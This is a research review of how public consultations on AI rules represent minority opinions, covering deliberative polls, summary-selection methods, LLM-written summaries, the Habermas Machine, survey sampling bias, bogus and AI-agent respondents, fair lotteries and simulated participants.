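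The agenda-control objection is therefore strongest against the claim that a deliberative poll shows what the public values. It is weaker if the organisers claim only to have learned what people think of particular options after considering them. Organisers who want to make the broader claim could first collect proposals from the public, as Konya and colleagues did on Remesh, and then hold a deliberative poll on them. Someone would still have to shorten the list, and a rule that guarantees places to minorities would do this better than a vote count, since a proposal that only a tenth of people support at first may gain support once others have heard the case for it.

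## Controlled experiments on discussion and on summaries

Discussion may increase support for an unpopular proposal or reduce it further. Experiments can help show which happens by comparing people who discussed a subject with similar people who did not. They can also test whether participants recognise their own views in the organiser's summary.

### What discussion might do to dissenters

Critics of deliberation fear that group members' views will converge, because people want approval and avoid open disagreement. They also fear that groups move to extremes. Sunstein (2000, *Yale Law Journal*) quotes one explanation for this, that members become reluctant to mention information that contradicts an emerging consensus. Men and people with more money or education may also prevail, since they may speak more confidently and others may listen to them more.

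Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022), in *Deliberative Distortions?*, looked for all of these effects in 21 deliberative polls on subjects from foreign policy to health care. The polls had 5,736 participants in 372 small groups. The researchers tracked each group's opinion on each issue, which gave 2,601 cases, and converted every answer to a scale from 0 to 1. They measured convergence as the fall in the standard deviation within a group. They also measured how far the group's average moved towards the end of the scale it already leaned to, and how far towards the original average of its more advantaged members.

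| Feared effect | Average size | Share of cases in which it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Members converge | 0.013 | 59.5% |
| Group moves towards an extreme | −0.022 | 45.4% |
| Group moves towards its advantaged members | −0.015 to 0.008 | 44.7% to 48.5% |

A negative figure means that the opposite happened on average. All the effects are tiny. In a group of 20 people with a moderate spread of opinion, two members each moving a tenth of the scale towards the centre would produce more convergence than the average here. The effects were tiny even though people did change their opinions, with the average answer changing by 0.20. Advantaged and disadvantaged members tended to move towards each other, and the advantaged moved slightly further, whether advantage was defined by gender, education or income.

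This is good evidence that discussion need not distort opinion, although one of the researchers, Fishkin, developed deliberative polling. They think the method explains the result. Participants don't have to reach a decision, organisers discourage shows of hands, and everyone gives their final opinion in an anonymous questionnaire. A company that instead asked small groups to agree on a list of principles would lose some of these protections.

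Results for deliberation in general are more mixed. A review of 80 papers found that about half reported more polarisation and half less. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion rather than Polarization* (Esterling, Fung and Lee, 2019) studied small groups in a large randomised experiment and reported one of the more favourable results.

The 21 polls provide little evidence about the minorities a model developer might worry about. The researchers defined advantage by gender, education and income, so ethnic minorities or disabled people could have fared differently. The researchers also had no control group and compared participants' answers only with their earlier ones.

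### Who changes places with whom

When a group converges, everybody may move towards the middle while the most sceptical person remains the most sceptical, or some sceptics may become supporters while some supporters develop doubts. The spread of opinion can fall by the same amount in both cases, so Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, measured opinion mixing, which is how much participants change places with one another.

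They used a statistic called Kendall's tau (τ). For every pair of participants, they checked whether the person who rated a proposal higher before the event still did so afterwards:

τ = share of pairs that keep their order − share of pairs that swap

τ is 1 if nobody changes places, even if everyone has become two points more favourable, and 0 if half the pairs swap. A lower τ means more mixing.

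The data came from three online deliberative polls. Meta's 2022 forum on virtual worlds had 6,342 participants in 32 countries, and its 2023 forum on chatbots had 1,529 who completed both surveys. Both forums had control groups. The third poll, Shaping Our Future, had 617 participants from 38 American colleges and universities in 2021. It had no control group, so the researchers used it only to study what happened during the discussions.

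At all three events, organisers assigned participants to small groups at random. This kept like-minded people, who are especially likely to push each other to extremes, from choosing to be in the same group.

| | 2022 participants | 2022 control group | 2023 participants | 2023 control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median τ | 0.248 | 0.296 | 0.327 | 0.385 |
| Pairs that swapped, from the median τ | 38% | 35% | 34% | 31% |
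| Median change in variance | −4.0% | −6.8% | −9.3% | −5.8% |
| Questions on which variance rose | 28 of 71 | 2 of 71 | 4 of 44 | 1 of 44 |

Participants mixed more than the control group on 69 of 71 questions in 2022 and 41 of 44 in 2023. The effect is consistent but small, at about three extra swapped pairs in every hundred. Most of the swapping also occurred in the control group, who never attended, presumably because few people answer a survey exactly the same way twice.

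Opinions in the control groups nearly always narrowed, which suggests that some of the convergence in the 21 earlier polls had nothing to do with discussion. A 6% fall in variance is about a 3% fall in the standard deviation. From a mid-range standard deviation of 0.245, that is a drop of roughly 0.007, about half the 0.013 drop that Luskin and colleagues found.

Discussion often left people further apart at the 2022 forum, but at the 2023 forum, which was about chatbots, the spread of opinion narrowed on 40 of 44 questions. It narrowed by more than 10% on 20 questions, compared with 6 in the control group. This is some evidence that discussing rules for AI brings people closer together than reconsidering the questions alone does.

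The control groups received no briefing and heard no experts, so the comparison can't show whether talking or another part of the event caused these changes. Goyal and colleagues describe the assignment to treatment or control as random, but most of the people invited to the 2023 forum did not take part. Those who gave up a weekend to attend may have been more willing to reconsider their opinions than those who didn't.

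### What an average can hide

None of these measures follows an opinion minority. Suppose 100 people rate a proposal from 0 to 10. Ninety give it a 7 and ten give it a 2, so the average is 6.5. After the discussion, the average is 7.0. That could have happened in several ways:

| What happened | Majority's rating | Minority's rating | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone moved a little | 7.5 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
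| Only the majority moved | 7.56 | 2 | 7.0 |
| The minority gave way | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

A report that average support rose by half a point fits all three rows. The spread of opinion would distinguish the last row from the other two, but it would not show why the ten people changed their views.

Opinion mixing can't settle this either. In the last row, τ falls to about 0.82 because the ten are now tied with everyone else, and random tie-breaking puts about half of them ahead in any comparison. Goyal and colleagues suggest that reordering may be a sign of genuine reconsideration, but a minority giving in also produces it.

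The researchers came closest to measuring what happens to dissenters when they checked whether people who started far from the average moved towards it. This always happens to some extent, because an unusually high or low answer is partly chance. On a measure of this movement where purely random answers would score 0.71, participants in the 2023 forum scored 0.564 and the control group 0.526. The gap was smaller in 2022, when participants scored 0.591 and the control group 0.582. Discussion therefore seems to have moderated outlying opinions slightly, without coming close to eliminating them.

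People in the minority can also fall silent during discussion. The final questionnaire partly protects against this, since someone who said nothing for two days can still record a dissenting answer. But the rest of the group never hears that person's reasons, so the view cannot spread.

At Shaping Our Future, an average of 28% of participants said nothing about a given proposal. Goyal and colleagues had language models rate 6,232 statements from the transcripts on whether they supported the proposal, justified their position and added anything new. They scored each group's expressed support from 0 to 2. In groups that scored half a point higher, members' average rating of the proposal rose by 0.8 points more on the 0 to 10 scale. The average rating among members who had said nothing about the proposal rose by 0.6 points more.

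People who stayed quiet tended to move toward the positions of those who spoke. This tendency was stronger when speakers supported their positions with examples or anecdotes. New arguments had no detectable effect, though the data can't rule one out. This result is discouraging for a minority that relies mainly on a point nobody else has considered.

These are correlations, and the briefing might have already convinced some people, who then both spoke for a proposal and rated it higher afterwards. Judging what a statement supports is also subjective. Four human raters agreed unanimously on only 37.5% of a sample of 40, although the language model did about as well as any one of them. The silent participants' average also combines dissenters who kept quiet with supporters who had nothing to add. A better test would compare the final ratings of people who began in a minority on each question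 with those of similar people in the control group.

### Feeling represented and being represented

After the discussion or the vote, somebody has to condense the material into something a developer can read. The result can represent a participant in two senses.

Researchers can check whether a result represents participants by comparing it with their votes, without asking anyone's opinion of the outcome. Grossi distinguishes between reaching as many participants as possible and giving each group its proportional share. *Question the Questions* (2025) reports an audit of how well the questions put to experts in past deliberations represented the participants. The audit used justified representation to compare the questions a moderator chose with sets that an optimisation program selected and sets that language models wrote.

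Feeling represented is a participant's own judgement, and it can differ from the audit in either direction. A participant may feel well represented by a friendly but noncommittal sentence. Another may approve of one selected statement, and so count as represented in the audit, yet feel ignored because the list leaves out the issue that mattered most to them.

In a 2024 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Venkat randomised a nationally representative sample across three ways of reducing an online discussion to a small set of comments. Venkat then asked participants how well the comments represented their concerns.

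The first was Polis's own summary, based on its opinion groups. The second drew on social choice theory and was designed to include every perspective, like the selection methods of Halpern and colleagues. The third drew on a branch of logic that studies which arguments conflict, and was designed to keep each perspective free of contradictions. *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) describes a method of this type. It combines comments that don't conflict into points of view, and can then choose those that fully represent as many participants as possible.

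People consistently felt better represented by the social-choice method than by Polis. In the comparisons on Remesh votes, rules designed for representation also left fewer people without an opinion they approved of. Two different kinds of evidence favour these rules over the ones Polis uses, so a developer choosing between summaries has good reason to prefer them.

The trial is weaker evidence about small minorities, because an average can rise even if 5% of participants feel worse represented. Gelauff's review of earlier work on Polis cites no other randomised trial of Polis summaries, so the result also needs replication. Venkat says the social-choice method needs more theoretical work before it is suitable for real consultations.

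### How language models summarise minority opinions

Both Polis and its social-choice rival select sentences that participants wrote. Organisers can also ask a language model to write a summary, which reads better but may leave out some participants' views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured such omissions with a dataset called DeliberationBank.

For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five language models produced 750 summaries of subsets of these opinions. Another 4,500 people then wrote their own opinion, read a summary and rated it from 1 to 5 on criteria that included how well it reflected their perspective. The researchers used these ratings to train a small model, DeliberationJudge, that predicts how well a summary represents a given opinion. They then had 18 language models summarise the original opinions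 and used DeliberationJudge to score the summaries.

The researchers identified minority opinions with software that picks out texts similar in meaning to few others. On average, these opinions scored 0.036 lower than the rest on a scale from 0 to 1, while randomly chosen sets of the same size scored only 0.001 lower. The gap was similar for all 18 models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so choosing a different model would not have removed it. The gap is modest. Because of how the researchers rescaled the ratings, 0.036 corresponds to about 0.3 points on the original five-point scale.

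The researchers also recruited 2,000 new participants and asked them whether their opinion differed from most Americans'. Half wrote about tariffs and half about how AI had changed their lives. Those who said their opinion differed also scored lower, by as much as 0.08 on tariffs (about 0.6 points on the five-point scale) and about 0.02 on AI.

The people who said they felt in the minority were almost entirely different from those an algorithm picked out for unusual answers. On both questions, fewer than 10% of the opinions in either set were also in the other. One person who felt in the minority had written that judging the tariffs would take more data, which many others thought too. Someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha gave a very rare answer but didn't feel in the minority. An organiser who uses only one of these methods will therefore miss most of the people the other would find.

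These results show a consistent pattern, but they don't prove that minorities would feel less represented, because DeliberationJudge's scores are only predictions of people's ratings. They correlated moderately with real ratings, at about 0.48, compared with 0.20 for the best general-purpose model. DeliberationJudge may also be less accurate on unusual opinions because its training data contained few of them, and the comparison with random sets can't rule that out.

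A summary of 300 opinions can fairly leave out incidental details such as the kombucha. Omitting a minority's position on the question itself would be more serious, and the tariff result suggests that this can happen. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* cites the under-representation of minorities in such summaries as a known problem with having language models rewrite what people said, and deals only with selecting participants' own words.

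### Dissenters and the Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, was designed to give dissenters a second chance (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). It ran on Chinchilla, a language model that newer ones surpassed long ago, so its results are now mainly of historical interest as a test of the procedure.

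Participants in Britain worked in small groups, usually of five, without talking to each other:

1. Each person wrote a private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them.
3. The system held a simulated election with the predicted rankings and showed the group the most successful drafts.
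4. Members ranked these drafts and wrote criticisms of the winner.
5. The system wrote revised statements in response, and the members ranked those.

More than 5,700 people took part in the experiments. In one experiment, the researchers trained some participants as mediators and promised them a bonus for writing popular statements. Other participants preferred the system's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Participants also preferred the revised statements to the initial ones about two thirds of the time.

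To measure how much weight dissenters got, Tessler and colleagues used software to place every text on a line between agreeing and disagreeing with a proposal. They calculated which mix of majority and minority opinion best matched the group statement's position. On average, minorities made up 29% of a group, and their weight in the initial statements was 0.29. After the criticisms, it rose to 0.36. If the majority's average position were 10 and the minority's were 0, the statement would move from 7.1 to 6.4.

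The revised text therefore gave dissenters more than their proportional share. But people's opinions tended to move towards the majority. In rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew 29% to 32% of the time, while the minority grew 20% to 26% of the time. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Tessler and colleagues found no sign that people moved towards the majority merely because they had read more statements on its side. When another 372 participants read and rated each other's opinions without any group statement, agreement did not increase.

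A minority could have more influence on the wording and still lose members. Whether that is bad depends on whether they were persuaded or gave in, which is again hard to tell.

The weight of 0.36 may also overstate what dissenters gained. A vague statement would also sit near the middle of the line, so it would seem to give the minority more weight without including any of its arguments. When 155 outside judges compared the system's statements with the human mediators', they found the system's better at capturing the majority's perspective but no different in whether they included the minority's. The judges did not see the revised statements, so this doesn't show that the criticisms had no effect, but it suggests that participants liked the system for some reason other than better treatment of minorities.

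Small groups also limit the protection, more so than in deliberative polls. If 5% of the public holds a view, about 77% of random groups of five will contain nobody who holds it, so no critic in those groups can ask for its inclusion.

Later criticism has focused on the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that designing a system to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never made consensus the goal of deliberation. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects that the system gives humans a secondary role. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated Volpe's objection, pointing out that a group statement can report a range of opinions and that people may endorse it because it describes their disagreement fairly. Such a statement would serve a minority well, but rewarding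 endorsement does not particularly favour it over a bland one.

A follow-up paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), suggests changing the rule for the simulated election to amplify minority voices. Researchers had already compared rules in a predecessor of the system, ranging from counting everyone equally to considering only the most dissatisfied member. The latter rule resembles the lowest-group score on Remesh. The operator therefore chooses how much weight dissenters get, and participants are unlikely to notice the choice.

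Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, in a May 2025 letter to *Science*, suspect that participants trusted the system partly because they saw it as objective and misunderstood choices such as how it ranks statements, according to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a summary by the research lab MINT. If so, some people felt represented because they thought a machine was neutral, whatever the statement contained. Researchers could test this by showing all participants the same statements and telling a random half that a person had written them.

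## Who takes part, and who is missing

Selection rules and summaries can use only the opinions of people who took part, and organisers find those people in different ways. Many Polis organisers circulate a link, and anyone who hears about it can vote. Others buy a sample from an opt-in panel, whose members usually earn small rewards for answering surveys. The panel company sets a quota for each demographic category and admits people until every quota is full. Anthropic's 2023 exercise relied on a survey company to match participants to the population.

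Random selection starts from a list of nearly everybody, such as the postal service's list of home addresses. Organisers draw addresses at random and invite the residents. Some kinds of people accept more often than others, so organisers stratify, which means sorting the volunteers by traits such as age and education and drawing the right number from each category. Citizens' assemblies typically end up demographically similar to the population, according to *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026).

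An open invitation can attract enormous numbers, but numbers don't make up for a lopsided turnout. *Missing data as data* gives a formula for the effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate:

effective size ≈ f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

Here f is the share of the population that took part, and ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion in question. Suppose American adults are evenly split on whether chatbots should seem human, but supporters are 17% more likely than opponents to vote. If a million of the roughly 260 million adults vote, about 54% of the votes will be in favor. Although ρ is only about 0.005, the million votes are about as accurate as a random sample of 150 people.

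Something similar happened with surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in India in 2021. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares a large non-random survey, which had a median of 25,000 responses, to a designed one that had 2,700. The large survey overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by an average of 37 percentage points, and the small one by 14.

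### Matching traits without matching opinions

Quotas rest on the assumption that people who match in age and education also match in opinion, which can fail. For example, a hypothetical town has 10,000 adults, half of them under 45. When asked whether chatbots should be forbidden to keep any record of a conversation, 20% of the younger adults and 40% of the older ones say yes, which makes 30% overall.

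Suppose first that only age affects who takes part, and that 10% of younger adults and 5% of older adults do. The sample then has 500 younger and 250 older people, and 27% of all participants want the ban. The organisers weight the sample by counting each older participant twice, which gives both halves of the town equal influence and produces the correct answer of 30%.

Suppose people who want the ban are also half as likely to take part as others their age, perhaps because they dislike giving personal information to a survey company.

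| What affects taking part | Younger participants in favour | Older participants in favour | All participants | After weighting by age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age only | 20% | 40% | 27% | 30% |
| Age and opinion | 11% | 25% | 15% | 18% |

The sample is now perfectly balanced by age, but the result is still 18%, which is 12 points too low. Using age quotas or a sample a hundred times as large would give the same result.

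Low participation among objectors could change which statements enter a constitution. At the cutoff used in 2023, a statement could pass despite objections from 15% of participants if the objectors were spread evenly across both opinion groups. If objectors were half as likely as others to take part, a statement that 26% of the public rejected could pass.

*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (2024) makes the same distinction. Weighting can easily correct for demographic groups that answer less often, provided the organisers know each group's true size. It can't correct for certain types of people *within* a group answering less often, because it assumes that those who answered resemble those who didn't. That is a strong assumption when American election polls commonly have response rates below 2%, as *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*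 (2025) reports.

Elections provide a rare check on polls because officials later count the real votes. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) examines a large 2024 poll with a sample matched to the population. The poll underestimated Donald Trump's share of the vote. It still underestimated his share across all states when the researchers counted every possibly dishonest answer as a vote for him.

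*Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (Lafférs et al., 2026) estimated how much answers to an American election survey would change after correcting for a link between people's opinions and their refusal to respond. The correction changed the answers substantially for a few attitudes and hardly at all for most. Attitudes to AI could well be among those that change substantially, because in the 2023 dialogues on Remesh, people who were more excited about AI were more likely both to take part and to support the policies.

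### Three votes on each statement

Even a perfectly representative sample can contain too few members of a minority to measure their views. Participants in Anthropic's 2023 exercise cast 38,252 votes on 275 statements, an average of about 139 votes per statement. A group that made up 2% of the sample would have cast about three votes on each statement, and a group that made up 5% would have cast about seven.

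| Group's share of the sample | Members | Average votes per statement | Lowest plausible approval if all those votes are "agree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 3 | 29% |
| 5% | 50 | 7 | 59% |
| 10% | 100 | 14 | 77% |

The last column is the lower end of a 95% confidence interval. If three members of the small group vote on a statement and all agree, it is still quite possible that most of the group rejects it. If five of seven agree, the group's true approval could be anywhere from 29% to 96%. If the group has 20 members and each sees a random 14% of the 275 statements, about 14 statements would get no vote from the group.

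The votes are more useful for finding broad patterns. A group of 5% would have cast about 1,900 votes, so an organiser could probably tell whether its members disagreed with everyone else unusually often, or disagreed on a subject that many statements covered. But a developer chooses principles one statement at a time. To measure a 2% group's approval of each statement to within 10 percentage points, the 2023 exercise would have needed about 690 members of the group, which would require a sample of nearly 35,000 people.

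If organisers asked everyone to vote on a short list, about 96 members would be enough. They can also oversample, which means recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would call for. Pew Research Center (2023) recruited extra Hispanic men, Black men and Asian adults for a survey that autumn, then weighted their answers down so that each group had its correct share of influence on the national result.

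Oversampling makes a survey's overall estimates less precise. Pew had 8,842 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 points, whereas a simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.0. Unequal weights explain part of the difference. On Polis, every participant counts equally in forming the opinion groups, so the extra participants would move the map and the group boundaries. If organisers weighted participants to correct for this, they could measure the minority's opinion more precisely, but its members would have no more influence than before.

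A separate consultation avoids this difficulty. Organisers hold a conversation only for members of the group, who write statements and vote on them. The organisers then put the results to everybody else or send them directly to the developer. This can show disagreements within the group, and it lets members see each other's statements, which they may never do in a large conversation. If organisers recruit through an association, though, they will mostly reach its active members, who may not think like the rest of the group. Somebody also still has to decide what happens when the group and the general public disagree.

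Both remedies work for groups that organisers can identify by a trait. They are much less useful for people who hold a minority opinion, because organisers can't oversample them without first asking people what they think.

### Errors in opt-in panels

Opt-in panels are least accurate for some small groups, although companies sell them partly as a cheap way to find more members of such groups. In 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to about 30,000 American adults, half from three opt-in sources and half from three panels recruited through randomly selected addresses. It compared the answers with government data on subjects such as health, work and housing. The opt-in samples used quotas for age by gender, race and ethnicity, and education, and Pew weighted all six samples in the same way. The average error was still 5.8 points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the random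 ones, according to Pew's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

The figures for subgroups come from Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023):

| Group | Average error, opt-in samples | Average error, random panels |
|---|---|---|
| Ages 18 to 29 | 11.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Hispanic adults | 10.8 points | 3.6 points |
| Black adults | 7.2 points | 3.8 points |

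The opt-in samples had small errors for people aged 65 and over, at 2.6 points. All three random panels also erred, overestimating turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration. People who vote are apparently also more willing to join a panel.

Much of the opt-in error seems to come from bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward and tend to answer "yes" to everything. On average, 8% of opt-in respondents answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 questions, many of them about uncommon experiences. The figure was 15% among those who said they were under 30 and 19% among those who said they were Hispanic. Bogus respondents probably claim to belong to these groups, perhaps because they expect researchers to want respondents from them. Pew doesn't think young or Hispanic people are less honest.

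Quotas and weighting can make this worse because they treat the claimed age or ethnicity as true. A company that struggles to fill its quota of young Hispanic men may fill it with people who are neither young nor Hispanic.

Bogus respondents can also make a rare opinion look more common than it is. Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) describes a December 2023 opt-in poll that appeared to show that one in five young Americans thought the Holocaust was a myth. Pew asked its randomly recruited panel and found that only 3% of people under 30 agreed, according to WPXI. If 15% of a sample agrees with everything and 3% of the rest holds the view, the poll will show about 18% agreement.

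On Polis, people who agree with everything raise every statement's score. If half of a group's real members approve a statement, but 15% of its recorded members are bogus and always click "agree", the group's approval appears to be 57.5%. A rule based on the least supportive named group is especially vulnerable, because the extra agreement would fall mainly in the groups that bogus respondents claim to belong to. A screening question that lists topics may not keep them out, because someone who ticks every topic will also tick generative AI.

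Organisers can reduce the problem. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) tested three remedies on an opt-in sample of 11,114 people. The cheapest was to add trap questions whose true answer is almost certainly "no". One in ten respondents, for example, claimed to have visited the International Space Station. In total, 18% of the sample answered "yes" to at least one of the four trap questions. Removing them cut the share of respondents who said "yes" to at least 10 of 15 other questions from 7% to 1%. An automated screening service did nearly as well, but it flagged almost half of the respondents.

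Matching people to voter records made the data worse. Many genuine respondents refused to give their name and address and dropped out of the sample, which raised the share of habitual yes-sayers to 12%. The same could happen to a consultation on AI that required proof of identity. It would lose people who care about privacy, and their opinions about AI may be distinctive.

### Answers written by language models

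Trap questions catch careless people, but a language model can pass them. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys on its own. It has a demographic profile, remembers its earlier answers, and imitates human reading times and typing errors. Using o4-mini, an OpenAI model long since surpassed, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks and never claimed an impossible experience, such as visiting the moon. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed the leading candidate in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 election. The polls averaged about 1,600 respondents.

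Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, objected that passing one survey is different from remaining on a real platform, where a fake participant also needs a credible account history and must pass identity and device checks. This is a fair point about what Westwood had shown. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it.

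*AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* later measured how common the problem is among 5,200 respondents on ten platforms. AI agents made up at most 1% on every platform except Amazon's MTurk, where 11% to 16% of responses failed the test. Those responses looked more like the work of older kinds of bots. Poor answers from real people were a far bigger problem. Prolific funded the study, and Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Westwood complained that outsiders can't check its detection tool.

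Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, chose their tests by trying them on 211 people they watched in person, only 2.4% of whom failed. On seven platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6% on Prolific, not significantly higher than among the people watched in person, to 41% on MTurk. The other five had rates between 9% and 20%. Some of the respondents who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers, and most of the samples had only about 100 respondents. Still, the choice of platform mattered a great deal in both studies.

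Both studies mostly concern people trying to earn money. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, one agent whose designer knew the tests in advance escaped detection every time, but it cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That cost would deter a fraudster who wants the payment but would hardly deter someone who wants to change the rules of a widely used AI model, and it may fall.

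Very few fake votes might be enough to block a statement, because each statement gets so few real ones. In the 2023 vote, about 49 of an average statement's 139 votes would have come from the smaller opinion group. If 90% of both groups approved the statement, five or six extra disagreements in the smaller group would have pushed it below the cutoff. Fake participants who voted alike on enough statements might form their own opinion group and gain a veto over every statement. There is no sign that anybody tried this in 2023, but giving small groups a veto creates an incentive to create fake groups.

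Real participants also use language models for help. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study on Prolific copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Such help matters more for writing statements than for clicking "agree", because a participant with an unusual concern may submit a chatbot's smoother, more conventional version of it.

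Random selection from a list of addresses offers the best protection against AI participants, since a program can't add itself to the list. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that people selected in advance by researchers may still use AI to answer, but that the threat is much greater when an AI can sign itself up.

### Refusals and fair lotteries

A weekend of live video discussion is harder to fake than a vote, but it also requires a large commitment. Fewer than 10% of the people interviewed for Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots took part, but about 99% of participants completed both surveys.

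Refusal was therefore a much bigger source of possible bias than dropout. The control group can't reveal that bias, because it also consisted of people who had expressed interest. Organisers could learn more by putting a few of the survey questions to people who decline to take part and comparing their answers with the participants'.

When more people volunteer than an event can hold, organisers can draw a balanced panel by lottery. Quotas then conflict with giving every volunteer the same chance. If 80 graduates and 20 non-graduates volunteer for ten places and each group must fill five, any lottery that meets the quotas gives graduates an average chance of about 6% and non-graduates 25%.

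With several quotas at once, however, a careless selection method creates unnecessary unfairness. Suppose a two-person panel must have one man and one woman, one of them young and the other old. The 20 volunteers are one young man, nine old men, nine young women and one old woman. The young man can be paired only with the old woman, while any of the nine old men can be paired with any of the nine young women, so 81 of the 82 valid pairs leave out the young man and the old woman.

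| | Chance for the young man and the old woman | Chance for each of the other 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Every valid pair equally likely | 1.2% | 11% |
| The rare pair drawn one time in ten | 10% | 10% |

*Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for finding lotteries like the one in the second row. Among lotteries that always meet the quotas, the method maximises the lowest chance of selection that any volunteer has, then the next-lowest, and so on. Organisers had already used it to select more than 40 assemblies when the paper appeared.

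This helps people with unusual combinations of traits, whom a cruder method might almost never choose, but it can't help people who never volunteered. Organisers could add a quota for opinion by asking volunteers one question on the subject, but they would first need a reliable estimate of how the whole public would answer it.

### Simulated participants

A developer might hope to fill the gaps with simulated people by giving a language model a demographic profile and asking it to vote or deliberate in character. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this against a 2017 deliberative poll in South Korea on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six recent models, they created 498 agents, each given the age, sex, province, occupation and party of one real respondent to the first survey. The agents read summaries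 of both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six, and the researchers asked for their opinions at each stage.

| Stage | Real panel in favour of resuming | Simulated panels in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Before information | 57.0% | 29% to 89% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34% to 63% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 31% to 49% |

The percentages leave out people who chose neither side. Only one of the six models began close to the real panel, and its agents moved 17 points in the wrong direction after reading the summaries. All six simulated panels ended with a majority for stopping construction, whereas the real panel favoured resuming it. Yet the models stated the real outcome correctly when the researchers asked directly.

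The agents' discussions looked convincing but had little to do with their changes of opinion. When the researchers let each agent see only its own contributions, the panels still ended up with similar opinions. Agents were also less likely to accept an argument attributed to another participant than one given without a source.

The test was somewhat unfair to the models. The real panel had a three-day session with experts and moderators, while the agents had short summaries and three rounds of debate. Five facts are also too few to describe a person well. *Simulating Public Opinion* (2025) argues that demographic traits alone often fail to capture people's opinions. Adding moral and other attitudes to the profiles helps, but a developer who already knows a person's attitudes has less need to simulate that person.

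Simulation is particularly unsuitable for finding minorities. In a separate test, Jang and colleagues gave 640 Korean personas questions from national surveys. Two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two real people. Most of the disagreement within each demographic category, where an opinion minority would be, was therefore missing. The personas also did poorly on differences between demographic groups, matching the direction found in the real survey in only 49 of 110 comparisons.

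Replacing a small group's three real votes on a statement with 300 simulated ones would make the result look more precise without making it more accurate. Simulated debates may still be useful before voting starts. The agents produced varied arguments for both sides, and an organiser could turn some into seed statements or briefing material for real people to judge. Jang and colleagues had no data to check whether the arguments covered what real minorities would say, so members of those groups would still need a chance to add their own.
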